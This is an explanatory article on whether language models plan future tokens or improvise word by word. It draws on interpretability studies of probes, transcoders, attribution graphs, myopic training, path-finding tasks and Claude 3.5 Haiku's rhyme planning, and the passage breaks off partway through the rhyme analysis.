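# Forward planning in language models and the view that they improvise word by word

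## What does it mean to say that a language model improvises?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next word. Chatbots and writing assistants run such a network in a loop, in which software picks a word according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Because each step yields at most one word, several writers have compared the result to improvised theatre, where performers make up a scene without a script. On this view, the assistant that a user talks to is a character whose lines, opinions and even secrets come into existence only as the words appear. But studies of the networks' internals since 2023, and especially since 2025, have reported internal representations of rhymes, answers and decisions that form some way ahead of the words. Whether those reports contradict the improvisation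 view depends on how the loop works and on what the view claims, and its proponents have claimed different things.

### How a transformer produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) explain in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors from the old ones. The hidden state at a given token position and layer is the vector that the layer produces at that position.

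Within a layer, an attention step first mixes information between positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both steps add their output to the hidden state instead of overwriting it:

hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and altering these networks, treats this running sum as a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to.

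At every position, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state. To update position t, the layer measures the similarity between the query at t and the key at each position up to and including t. It converts the similarities into weights aₜ₁, aₜ₂, …, aₜₜ that sum to one. It then takes the weighted average of the values, aₜ₁v₁ + aₜ₂v₂ + … + aₜₜvₜ, and applies a final linear map to get the attention output. Positions after t get a weight of zero, and attention is the only way information moves between positions, so information passes only from earlier text to later text.

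After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). One run of the network over the text is called a forward pass. A separate sampling procedure then picks the token. At a "temperature" of zero, it always picks the most probable one; at higher temperatures it draws at random, so less probable tokens are sometimes chosen. The chosen token is added to the text, and the next pass begins.

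The network reuses earlier computation when it generates each token. As Laus and colleagues explain, it first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every position, at every layer, in a memory called the KV cache. Each later pass processes only the newest token, whose query is compared with all the stored keys. If the hidden state at the end of one line of verse contains some representation of a word that could end the next line, then at each later step until that word is due, attention can draw on the keys and values computed from that state.

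A model cannot carry a private choice that differs from run to run while the text stays the same. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores of the possible next tokens, and the sampling procedure then selects one. Chance enters only at that selection, so two runs with the same text so far are in the same state. The cache just avoids computing that state again. The model can still carry a target that the text itself determines, such as a rhyme word that the previous line suggests.

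All of this holds both for base models, which are trained only to predict text, and for post-trained models, which are trained further to follow instructions or act as an assistant. Post-training changes the network's weights and hence its probabilities, but it doesn't change the loop. Laus and colleagues tested the instruction-following versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same token-by-token output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial assistant model from Anthropic.

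### Tools for looking inside

Nobody can tell from the output alone whether a hidden state represents a later word, so the research relies on a handful of instruments.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a hidden state, for instance whether the reply will end in "yes" or "no". If the probe succeeds on new examples, the hidden state contains information about that fact, but the network may not use that information.

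A feature is a direction or unit in the hidden states that responds to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active entries from a very large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so the experimenter does not have to name the concept in advance. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives this as the main contrast with probes.

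A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation by learning sparse features that reproduce how a component of the network turns its input into its output. A cross-layer transcoder does this across many layers at once. The one that Lindsey and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cautions that, for both sparse autoencoders and transcoders, no one can verify that a feature belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the reconstruction without a known correct answer.

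*Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper to the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, introduces a method for drawing attribution graphs using transcoders. An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered which others in producing one output token. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph runs from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the output "Austin". The graph describes the more readable stand-in for the original network, so it is only suggestive evidence of what happens in the original.

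In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to a hidden state, or turns a feature up or down, and watches the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as one of the most direct ways to test whether a feature influences behaviour or merely accompanies it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Dallas sentence with "Sacramento".

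Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), the experimenters asked a model for the capital of Italy and replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with one from "France". A swap in the top third of the layers had no effect, but a swap lower down changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The method thus shows where a piece of information is located and by which layer the rest of the network has finished using it. A related method damages a run and then restores some of its clean hidden states. In *recall and regurgitation in gpt2*, adding noise to the tokens of "Eiffel" cut the probability of "Paris" from about 0.93 to about 0.1. Restoring clean states helped most at the last token of "Eiffel", around layers ten to twenty, or at the end of the prompt in the later layers.

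### Role play without a script

The improvisation view is older than most of these experiments. Its main source is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer who publishes as janus. Janus proposed calling a network trained on next-token prediction a simulator, and calling the people and scenes in its text simulacra. The essay rejects the usual descriptions of such a network as an agent with goals of its own or an oracle that tries to give true answers. Janus compares the network to physical law, which governs a person who sits an exam but gets no credit for the result. Likewise, on this view, the beliefs and aims expressed in generated text belong to the character and not to the network. Janus wanted a word for something that "roleplays minus the implication that someone is behind the mask". The simulated characters may vanish when the scene changes, and their details need filling in only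 when the text calls for them.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (preprint May 2023, *Nature* November 2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds turned this into the version that most later writers cite. They wanted people to be able to use ordinary words such as "believes" about chatbots without ascribing human minds to software. They start with a simple chatbot, in which the developer places a hidden preamble before the user's first message. The preamble describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such an assistant plausibly would, which amounts to playing a part.

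But they find "role play" misleading in one respect, since it suggests an actor who has studied a character beforehand. A chatbot, they write, "does not commit to playing a single, well defined role in advance". They compare it to a performer in improvised theatre. At any point, many different characters could have produced the conversation so far, including, for example, both honest and dishonest ones. In their description, the chatbot maintains all of these characters in superposition, as a probability distribution that narrows as the dialogue goes on. They picture the possible continuations as a tree. Each sampled token follows one branch, and a user who returns to an earlier point and samples again may follow another.

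Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to guess it from yes-or-no answers. A human player would pick an object and stick to it. The chatbot, on their account, picks nothing and makes each answer fit the ones before, so the set of objects consistent with the answers shrinks with every question. Users can test this in interfaces that let them regenerate the last reply. The user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the chatbot will name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if the first reply had reported a choice made at the start.

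The authors make two qualifications that retellings often omit. First, they take no stance on whether characters are explicitly represented inside the network. Second, they are describing the base model. They call the effect of fine-tuning on this picture "unclear" and allow that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. This second qualification applies to most of the assistants that people now use, because they are post-trained.

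Stafford is less guarded in *"Yes, and" mode. Understanding language models as improv*, a newsletter essay that discusses the twenty-questions example. He writes that the model, like a good improviser, has formed "no commitment beyond being consistent with what has gone on before", and that its thoughts, if it has any, take definite form only when it needs them for the next utterance. He extends this from the secret object to the model's personality and intentions, which he thinks exist only in the performance.

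### What the guessing games establish

Several researchers have since run versions of the game. Shkolnikov gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked for the choice, the answers spread across the ten options. Any difference between the answers must arise after "DONE", because every run has the same text, and so the same state, up to that point. As a comparison, he wrote into the conversation that the secret choice was number 8. Both models then put about 99.9% of their answer probability on that choice. When he let a model's own sampled choice enter the text, its later answers matched that choice in about 99% of cases.

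*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a neater statistical test. After a model replies that it has thought of a number from one to ten, the experimenters ask, in separate runs, "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. If the model had fixed a number before the question and its answers were accurate, the probabilities of "yes" over the ten questions would sum to one. In 11 of the 17 models tested, the sum was 0.05 or less, which means that the model almost always answered "no", whichever number it was asked about. Three models had sums close to one, but for the GPT-4o version among them this looks like an accident, because its sum was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty.

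Their longer game is weaker evidence than it appears. GPT-4o answered comparison questions about an object it had supposedly chosen ("Is it heavier than a cat?") and contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average. Only 13.5% of games reached the limit of 250 questions without a contradiction. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stable hidden object. But when they told the model at every step which object it was, and gave it the correct rankings of weight, length and so on, still only 27.5% of games reached the limit. Most of the contradictions would therefore have occurred even if the model had not needed to keep track of a hidden object, and they probably reflect errors in comparing objects.

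Shanahan and colleagues mention a simple way around the difficulty in a footnote, which is to have the chatbot record an object in a monologue that the user does not see. Reasoning models do much the same when they write out a long working text before they answer. In a third experiment by Huang and colleagues, models had to carry four unstated numbers through a series of rearrangements, as in a magician's number trick, and finish with two numbers that match. The best model without such working text succeeded in 26% of attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, succeeded in all 150 attempts, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its writing the numbers out. In such cases the hidden object does exist, as tokens in the working text.

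Experiments with these games show that a model's statement about an earlier choice is poor evidence that it made one. They do not establish the broader conclusion of Huang and colleagues that language models are reactive solvers and not proactive planners, because every game asks for an arbitrary choice that the conversation leaves open, and none of the experiments examined the model's hidden states. By contrast, the text already narrows a rhyme to a few candidates and the answer to a sum to one, and a hidden state could represent these in every run.

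### A strong and a weak claim

"The model improvises" can mean two things. The strong improvisation claim is that a model represents and uses no target beyond the next token. The weak improvisation claim is that a model does not fix the full text before producing it, though it may have partial targets.

Stafford's wording comes closest to the strong claim, although he speaks of the next utterance, which may run to many tokens. Lindsey and colleagues tested a version of the strong claim, which they call "pure improvisation", in their work on rhyme. In that setting, it would mean that the model reconciles rhyme and meaning only at the last word of the line. Shanahan and colleagues need only the weak claim. Janus did not hold the strong claim either. *Simulators* observes that training on the next token still rewards a network for considering the future when doing so improves its current prediction.

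Evidence against the strong claim has to come from inside the network. Researchers would have to show that a hidden state at an earlier position represents a later word before that word appears, and that changing this representation, by steering or patching, changes what the model goes on to write. A successful probe is not enough, because it may be picking up the same clues that a human reader would use. After "once upon a", for example, almost any record of the text so far allows a good guess at "time". One sound demonstration would refute the strong claim as a statement about all generation, but it would not show how often models work that way. A failed search would be only weak evidence for the claim, since the tools miss features.

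Regenerating a model's answer cannot show whether the model planned it ahead, though the test works well for twenty questions. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model with a fact stored in its weights will give answers with much the same meaning each time the user regenerates them, whereas the answers of a model that is making things up will vary. A model asked for the capital of France will name Paris every time. It may have represented "Paris" from the start of the sentence, or it may have arrived at the name only when it reached that point in the sentence, and the transcripts would be identical in both cases.

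Evidence that the wording itself exists in advance would refute the weak claim. Researchers would need to read a whole reply, or nearly all of it, from the hidden states before its first token, and to show that the reply depends on what they had read. A behavioural sign would be a model that returned to the same wording after an experimenter had forced a different word on it early in the sentence. Everyday experience favours the weak claim, since the same request yields differently worded replies at ordinary temperatures. The claim can also hold at temperature zero, where the prompt determines the whole reply and regeneration gives the same text each time, because a rule can determine a result that nobody has yet worked out. For example, the thousandth digit of the square root of two is settled, but someone who computes the digits in order does not know it on reaching the tenth.

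## What would count as planning, and why might next-word training produce it?

Take the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave to a family of open models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article and a noun always come next, and that the noun is "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3 and "auditor" with probability 0.1. The article comes first, but in English it depends on the noun. A perfect predictor must therefore add up the nouns that go with each article:

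P("an") = P("accountant") + P("auditor") = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

P("a") = P("bookkeeper") = 0.3

Once the software has sampled an article, only the nouns that fit it remain possible. After "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and "auditor" has the remaining 0.14. After "a", only "bookkeeper" fits. Over many runs, each noun therefore appears with its original probability.

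This is an old puzzle in interpretability. *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how GPT-2 can choose "an" when it outputs only one word at a time. The post identifies a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an", but does not fully answer the question.

The same kind of sum applies to text of any length. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, start from a model that scores complete responses and work out what score a token-by-token model must give each next token to produce the same responses equally often:

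score of a token = its own immediate score + log of the sum of exp(score) over every token that could follow it

Each score inside the sum contains the same term for the token after that, and so on to the end of the response. In the example, the article has an immediate score of zero and the nouns have scores of log 0.6, log 0.3 and log 0.1, so the score of "an" is log(0.6 + 0.1), or log 0.7. Nobody could calculate these scores exactly for a long response, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length. But a model that had learned good approximations would in effect be looking ahead, even though it outputs only the next token.

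A model can get the sum right without planning, because the sum constrains only the output. Phrases like this one might be common enough in the training text for a model to learn that "an" follows them 70% of the time, without representing any noun. Even a model that does represent the nouns may not have chosen one. It could have features for all three active at once, and the sampling procedure would then rule some of them out.

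### Three definitions

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, which they call forward planning, is that the model has an internal representation of a token or concept at least two positions ahead, and that this representation causes the model to produce it. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for the target. The article sentence is the shortest possible case, since the noun is two positions ahead with only the article in between. If a feature for "accountant" is active at "is", suppressing it should make both "an" and "accountant" less likely.

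Two of their counterexamples show what each condition excludes. In the first, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read "12" from the hidden state at "6", because the sequence is predictable. But the model only needs to add two to the latest number, so the "12" may have no effect on its output. In the second, a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin". It may well represent "Austin" as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the representation does not help produce "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital.

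If the "Austin" representation at "Texas" causes the word to appear two tokens later, the strong improvisation claim is false, even if the second condition, backward planning, is not met. Backward planning still matters because it separates a model that only has an answer ready from one that arranges its words to reach it. Arranging words this way is closer to what people usually mean by planning.

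*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinctions but makes causation part of the test for successful planning. It defines forward planning as creating a representation that encodes some property of a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to generate the words in between. Planning is successful if the representation helps cause the later word and the words in between make that word more likely. The target can be a property such as a rhyme sound, so a model can plan to end on "-ight" without having chosen between "night" and "light". The paper also distinguishes implicit plans, held in hidden states, from explicit plans that the model writes out.

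Researchers use a regeneration test to check whether the words before the target really lead to it. They take the second line of a couplet that a model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and remove its last word and the whole first line. The model then completes the line without any sign that it should rhyme. If it produces words that rhyme with "trick" more often than it does for lines written to other rhymes, the earlier words were already leading towards that sound.

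Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted criteria that software could apply to many prompts. They look for features from a sparse autoencoder that meet two tests:

- The feature encodes a future token. Researchers pass the feature's direction through the network's final output step and check whether the future token is among the highest-scoring words.
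- The feature influences what comes before that token. Subtracting it at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target from the output.

They classify a feature as planning if it meets both tests, and as improvisation if it encodes the future token but only has an effect immediately before that token appears. They don't classify cases where the target word already occurs in the prompt, since the model may just be copying it, or where the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

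Read literally, these criteria can never count the article sentence as planning, because "accountant" comes immediately after "an" and there is no token between them to change. Hanna and Ameisen would count the same mechanism as planning if a noun feature produced both words. Studies may therefore disagree about how common planning is partly because they define it differently. The criteria of Nainani and colleagues are also lenient in one respect. Subtracting a large vector may change the text for reasons unrelated to a plan, and the criteria, unlike the regeneration test, do not check whether the original words in between made the target more likely.

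### Information that the model does not use

All three definitions require more than a successful probe. In *Where's the Plan?*, a study of rhyme, Ma and Rui (2026) directly compare what a probe can read with what a model uses. They call a hidden state planning-compatible if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. They call it a causally active planning site only if patching in a state from a run with a different rhyme moves the output towards that rhyme. In two large open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme well at the line break, but patching there had almost no effect. Both models kept using the rhyming word of the first line.

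A probe can easily detect a copy of information that a transformer never uses. At the line break, an attention layer may copy information from the previous word as part of its ordinary processing. A probe will find that copy, but later layers and positions may get the information from the original word instead.

Steering can add information to a position as well as test for it, so a model that normally stores nothing there might still pick up a strong signal that an experimenter adds. This weakens Maar and colleagues' argument that an intervention could not predictably change the planned word unless the position already represented it. Activation patching is less open to this objection because the replacement state comes from another run of the same model. Steering and patching gave the same overall results in the three large models where Ma and Rui tried both, which is some reassurance about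 steering.

### How later errors shape earlier states

The way training attributes errors to a network's computations explains why a network trained to predict the next token would store information for later use.

In pre-training, the software runs the network over a passage of existing text. The loss at each position is −log of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually comes next. The software then computes a gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the total loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

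A hidden state affects the loss in two ways. It helps to predict the next token at its own position, and it supplies keys and values that attention reads at later positions. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write the gradient as a sum with these two parts:

total gradient = Σᵢ [effect of the computation at i on the loss at i + effect of the computation at i on the losses at all later positions j > i]

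Suppose a passage reads "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", and the network gives "accountant" too little probability after "an". The gradient from that error flows back through attention to the states at "records" and "is". If storing information about accountants in those states would have helped, training shifts the weights toward storing it, even if it doesn't help predict the word after "records".

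Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much models owe to this second part. They used "pre-caching" to mean that a model computes something of no use for its current prediction because it will help with later ones. Under the alternative, "breadcrumbs", the model computes what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. To tell the two apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot send gradients back to the hidden states of earlier positions. A myopic model can still read those states, but training never shapes them to help later positions. If it performs much worse than an ordinary model, the ordinary model must have relied heavily on pre-caching.

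They first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each step, the model receives a random number xₙ. Usually it only has to output that number, but with probability p it must output a sum over the previous ten numbers, sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀). A two-layer transformer would have difficulty computing all ten sines at the step where it must output the sum. It does better if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, then adds the stored values later.

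The ordinary models learned to do this. When p was 0.3, the loss, scaled by p, was 0.003 for the ordinary model and 1.03 for the myopic one, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even when p was 0.01, so that a stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed, the ordinary model's loss was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Probes also detected the sine of each number in the ordinary model's hidden states after the first layer. Gradients from later losses can therefore train a transformer to compute a value in advance, even if that value is seldom needed.

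The effect was much smaller in language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. They also gave a new model the ordinary model's past states and trained it only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do. In the Pythia family, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. But those runs started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the comparison is less clean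 than the one for GPT-2.

### Later tests of pre-caching

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, added a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, training will produce weights that compute it, and those weights may also compute it at positions where it has no present use. A feature that looks like preparation could therefore be a by-product of learning to compute it where it is useful.

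They found all three influences in a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so a model could ignore them when predicting the next move. Probes could still read those squares, though less well than the ones that mattered. Over the course of training, the gradients from later losses and from circuit sharing both helped the model represent those squares, while the gradient from the next-move loss had no detectable effect.

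In tiny models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues' version of myopic training raised the loss far more than Wu and colleagues had seen, to 3.29 from 2.53 with ordinary training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations still worked about as well in both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to depend on pre-caching. The two studies used different models and texts, and they also blocked gradients differently. Wu and colleagues let a later loss train the weights that turn earlier hidden states into keys and values, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that route too. Rofin and colleagues' myopic models therefore had less chance to learn to use information from earlier positions, which may explain part of the larger gap.

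Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They switched off one feature at a time and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the immediate one. A high ratio suggests that a feature mainly serves later positions. Features with very high or very low ratios often related to code or other formal text. They also trained a linear map to predict, from a hidden state, tokens up to five places further on. The features this map relied on tended to have low ratios, which means they mostly served the next token. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that such look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

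That conclusion depends on what they and Wu and colleagues mean by planning. Pre-caching is preparation with no present use, which excludes backward planning by definition. A feature for "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" improves the next prediction, so training on the loss at the article already reinforces it, as *Simulators* had observed in general terms. Myopic training would still reinforce it. The breadcrumbs results are therefore evidence about how models store material for later, but do not show that models fail to use a later word to choose an earlier one.

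Monea and colleagues tested whether a hidden state's two jobs, predicting the next token and holding information for later, interfere with each other. They inserted an extra position after every token so that each job could have its own position. This reduced the loss at every size they trained, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. But the extra position also gives the model more computation. A control version with the same extra step but no separation of the jobs achieved much of the gain, leaving separation with an advantage of about 0.02 at every size. The two jobs seem to interfere only mildly, and the comparison shows no sign that the interference increases as models grow. Holding information for later also includes remembering what the text has said, so not all of the interference is due to planning.

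### Does training on correct text discourage planning?

In pre-training, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan. They open with the suspicion that a next-token predictor is only an impressive "improv artist" and try to make that suspicion precise.

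They accept that a next-token predictor could in principle represent any distribution over texts, since the probability of a text is always a product of next-token probabilities. They also set aside the common objection that small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake, but the model may have learned a good plan and failed to carry it out. They worry instead that training may never produce an accurate predictor.

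Bachmann and Nagarajan's test is a path-finding puzzle. Several paths lead out from a start node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the connections are 3→12, 7→9, 9→4 and 7→3, the start is 7 and the goal is 4. The answer is 7, 9, 4. The only hard step is choosing 9 over 3, which is easy to do by working backwards from 4. But during training, the model sees the correct 9 before it predicts 4, so it can look up the connection that begins with 9 and ignore the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

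On longer paths, the model can use the cheat to predict almost every token. Only the first step still requires it to work backwards, and the loss on that one token gives little guidance. If the solution takes l operations in sequence, with C candidates for each, the model may have to search through Cˡ combinations, because one wrong operation makes the answer wrong. With ten candidates, that is 100 combinations for two operations and 100,000 for five.

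Transformers and Mamba, a model with a different design, both failed in the way this account predicts. On graphs with d paths, they found the right one about 1/d of the time, the rate expected by chance, although they had fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time on most graphs, even when it led to the wrong place. Training them to write the path in reverse made the task much easier. Hiding the correct answer tokens during training also helped, but only on some of the simpler graphs. On most of the others, models trained this way could not fit the training data.

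Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that fiction could suffer from the same problem. A novelist may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict that appears earlier in the book. A model that sees the correct conflict and backstory can learn to write the resolution without learning why the novelist needed them. Bachmann and Nagarajan predict that such a model would write arbitrary conflicts and contrived endings, but they did not test this conjecture.

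Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated and extended the path-finding experiment. On graphs with two paths, a model trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used. A model trained to predict the token after that as well reached 100% with half a million examples, although it still wrote one token at a time when tested. In a simplified version of the task, they proved that the extra target leads the network to attend first to the goal and then to the node before the goal, working backwards.

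They also tried a tree where every step is a choice, which rules out the cheat. Next-token training began to work on this task, and it improved with more data and larger models. Predicting several tokens still gave better results in most settings. The difference was greatest on a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. With next-token training, the model solved 10.4% of these puzzles, compared with 87.5% when it was trained on seven tokens at once. Together, the two graph tasks support a narrower version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument, which is that next-token training can teach planning but does so poorly when the correct text offers a shortcut. Some leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, are also trained on more than one future token, so the argument does not apply to them in its original form.

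Choosing between "a" and "an" is much easier than finding a path. The network has to get from the description to a noun and from the noun to its first sound, and training text contains many examples. With the invented numbers, a network that ignores the noun and gives "an" a probability of only 0.1 has an average loss of 1.64 at the article, compared with a best possible loss of 0.61, so training pushes it strongly to improve. The training text then supplies the right article, so the mistake adds no loss at the noun. When the network generates its own text, however, it writes "a" 90% of the time and ends up with "bookkeeper" in 90% of runs instead of the correct 30%. Next-token training should therefore produce short plans with an immediate benefit before it produces long ones.

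Blondel and colleagues partly defend teacher forcing. They prove that, if a model can represent any scoring function, training it token by token has the same best possible result as training it on whole responses. At that optimum, each token's score fully accounts for what may follow. This proof and Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments can both be right, because the experiments test what training finds, which may not be the optimum.

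Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could restore some of the pressure to plan. They have in mind a form in which the model writes its own response and training adjusts its parameters according to a reward for the result. Nobody corrects a bad early word, so the model has to continue from it. The mathematics of Blondel and colleagues shows how this should affect the probability of "an". Suppose a reward doubles the relative weight of responses that contain "accountant". The weights of the three nouns become 1.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The probability of "an" then rises from 0.70 to 0.81, although the reward was for the noun.

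There is little direct evidence for the suggestion. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses the effect of reinforcement learning theoretically, again using path-finding on graphs, but better path-finding does not by itself show that a model represents a target in its hidden states. Nainani and colleagues compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version and found that the tuning refined existing planning, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A reward for the final answer could also lead a model to write out its plan, if it has room. The model would then be planning explicitly, in Maar and colleagues' sense, which might make planning in its hidden states less necessary.

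## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku find its rhyme?

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises or plans its rhymes by giving it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most probable token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Anthropic's researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language account of the research, the team had set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected to see two parallel paths, one for sense and one for rhyme, that met at the last word.

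### Building an attribution graph

The finding came from an attribution graph, so its reliability depends partly on how researchers construct one. The method, which *Circuit Tracing* sets out, begins with the feed-forward steps, whose individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The cross-layer transcoder stands in for these steps. Each of its features reads the hidden state at one layer, computes a weighted sum of the numbers there, and is active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. An active feature then contributes to the feed-forward output at its own layer and at every later one:

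approximate output at layer L = sum, over all features at layers up to L, of (activity × the feature's output vector for layer L)

Training reduces both the squared difference between this sum and the true output and a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. In the 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active at each token. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy.

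An error of that size matters because mistakes at one layer feed into the next. When the researchers replaced all the feed-forward steps of a smaller, 18-layer model with its largest transcoder, the most probable next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study, adding back whatever the transcoder missed at every layer and position and copying the attention weights from the original model's run. The corrected version gives the same output as the original, but only for that prompt. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which can influence features, but nobody can tell what they represent or what caused them.

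Because the attention weights are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. In an invented example, a "rabbit" feature receives 5 from features for a rhyme sound, 2 from other features and −1 from an error node. Its total input is 6, most of it from the rhyme-sound features.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the arrows into each node so that their sizes add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of the arrows along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If a rhyme sound supplies half of the input to "rabbit", and "rabbit" supplies 40% of the input to the output word, that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Removing the least influential nodes typically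 makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The researchers then read text in which each remaining feature is active, label the feature, and group features that play a similar part in the prompt. For example, several related features may become a single "rabbit" group. Anthropic reports that this takes a few hours even for prompts of tens of words.

The graph can show that information about "rabbit" travels from the line break to the end of the next line, but because the attention weights are copied, it cannot show why the model attends to the line break at that point.

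The corrected version may also reach its output by different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose workings are known. A transcoder can rewrite the toy model's chain of several steps as a sum of single steps that produces the same behaviour, and the usual penalties on active features can encourage this. The paper also gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models.

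For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model. They label and group the features before they measure the effects. But the procedure holds the layers up to a chosen point at their altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. *Circuit Tracing* also explains that they typically try the change at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect, so the reported effects are closer to a best case than to an average.

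### Two candidates at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph backwards from the word "rabbit". Features active at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words that end in an "eet", "it" or "et" sound. These activate features for the candidates "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. At the end of the second line, the candidate features feed into others that promote "rabbit" as the next word. The full graph also contains features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab". The candidate features seem to be the ordinary ones for those words, which are also active when the words appear in the input, rather than features used only for planning.

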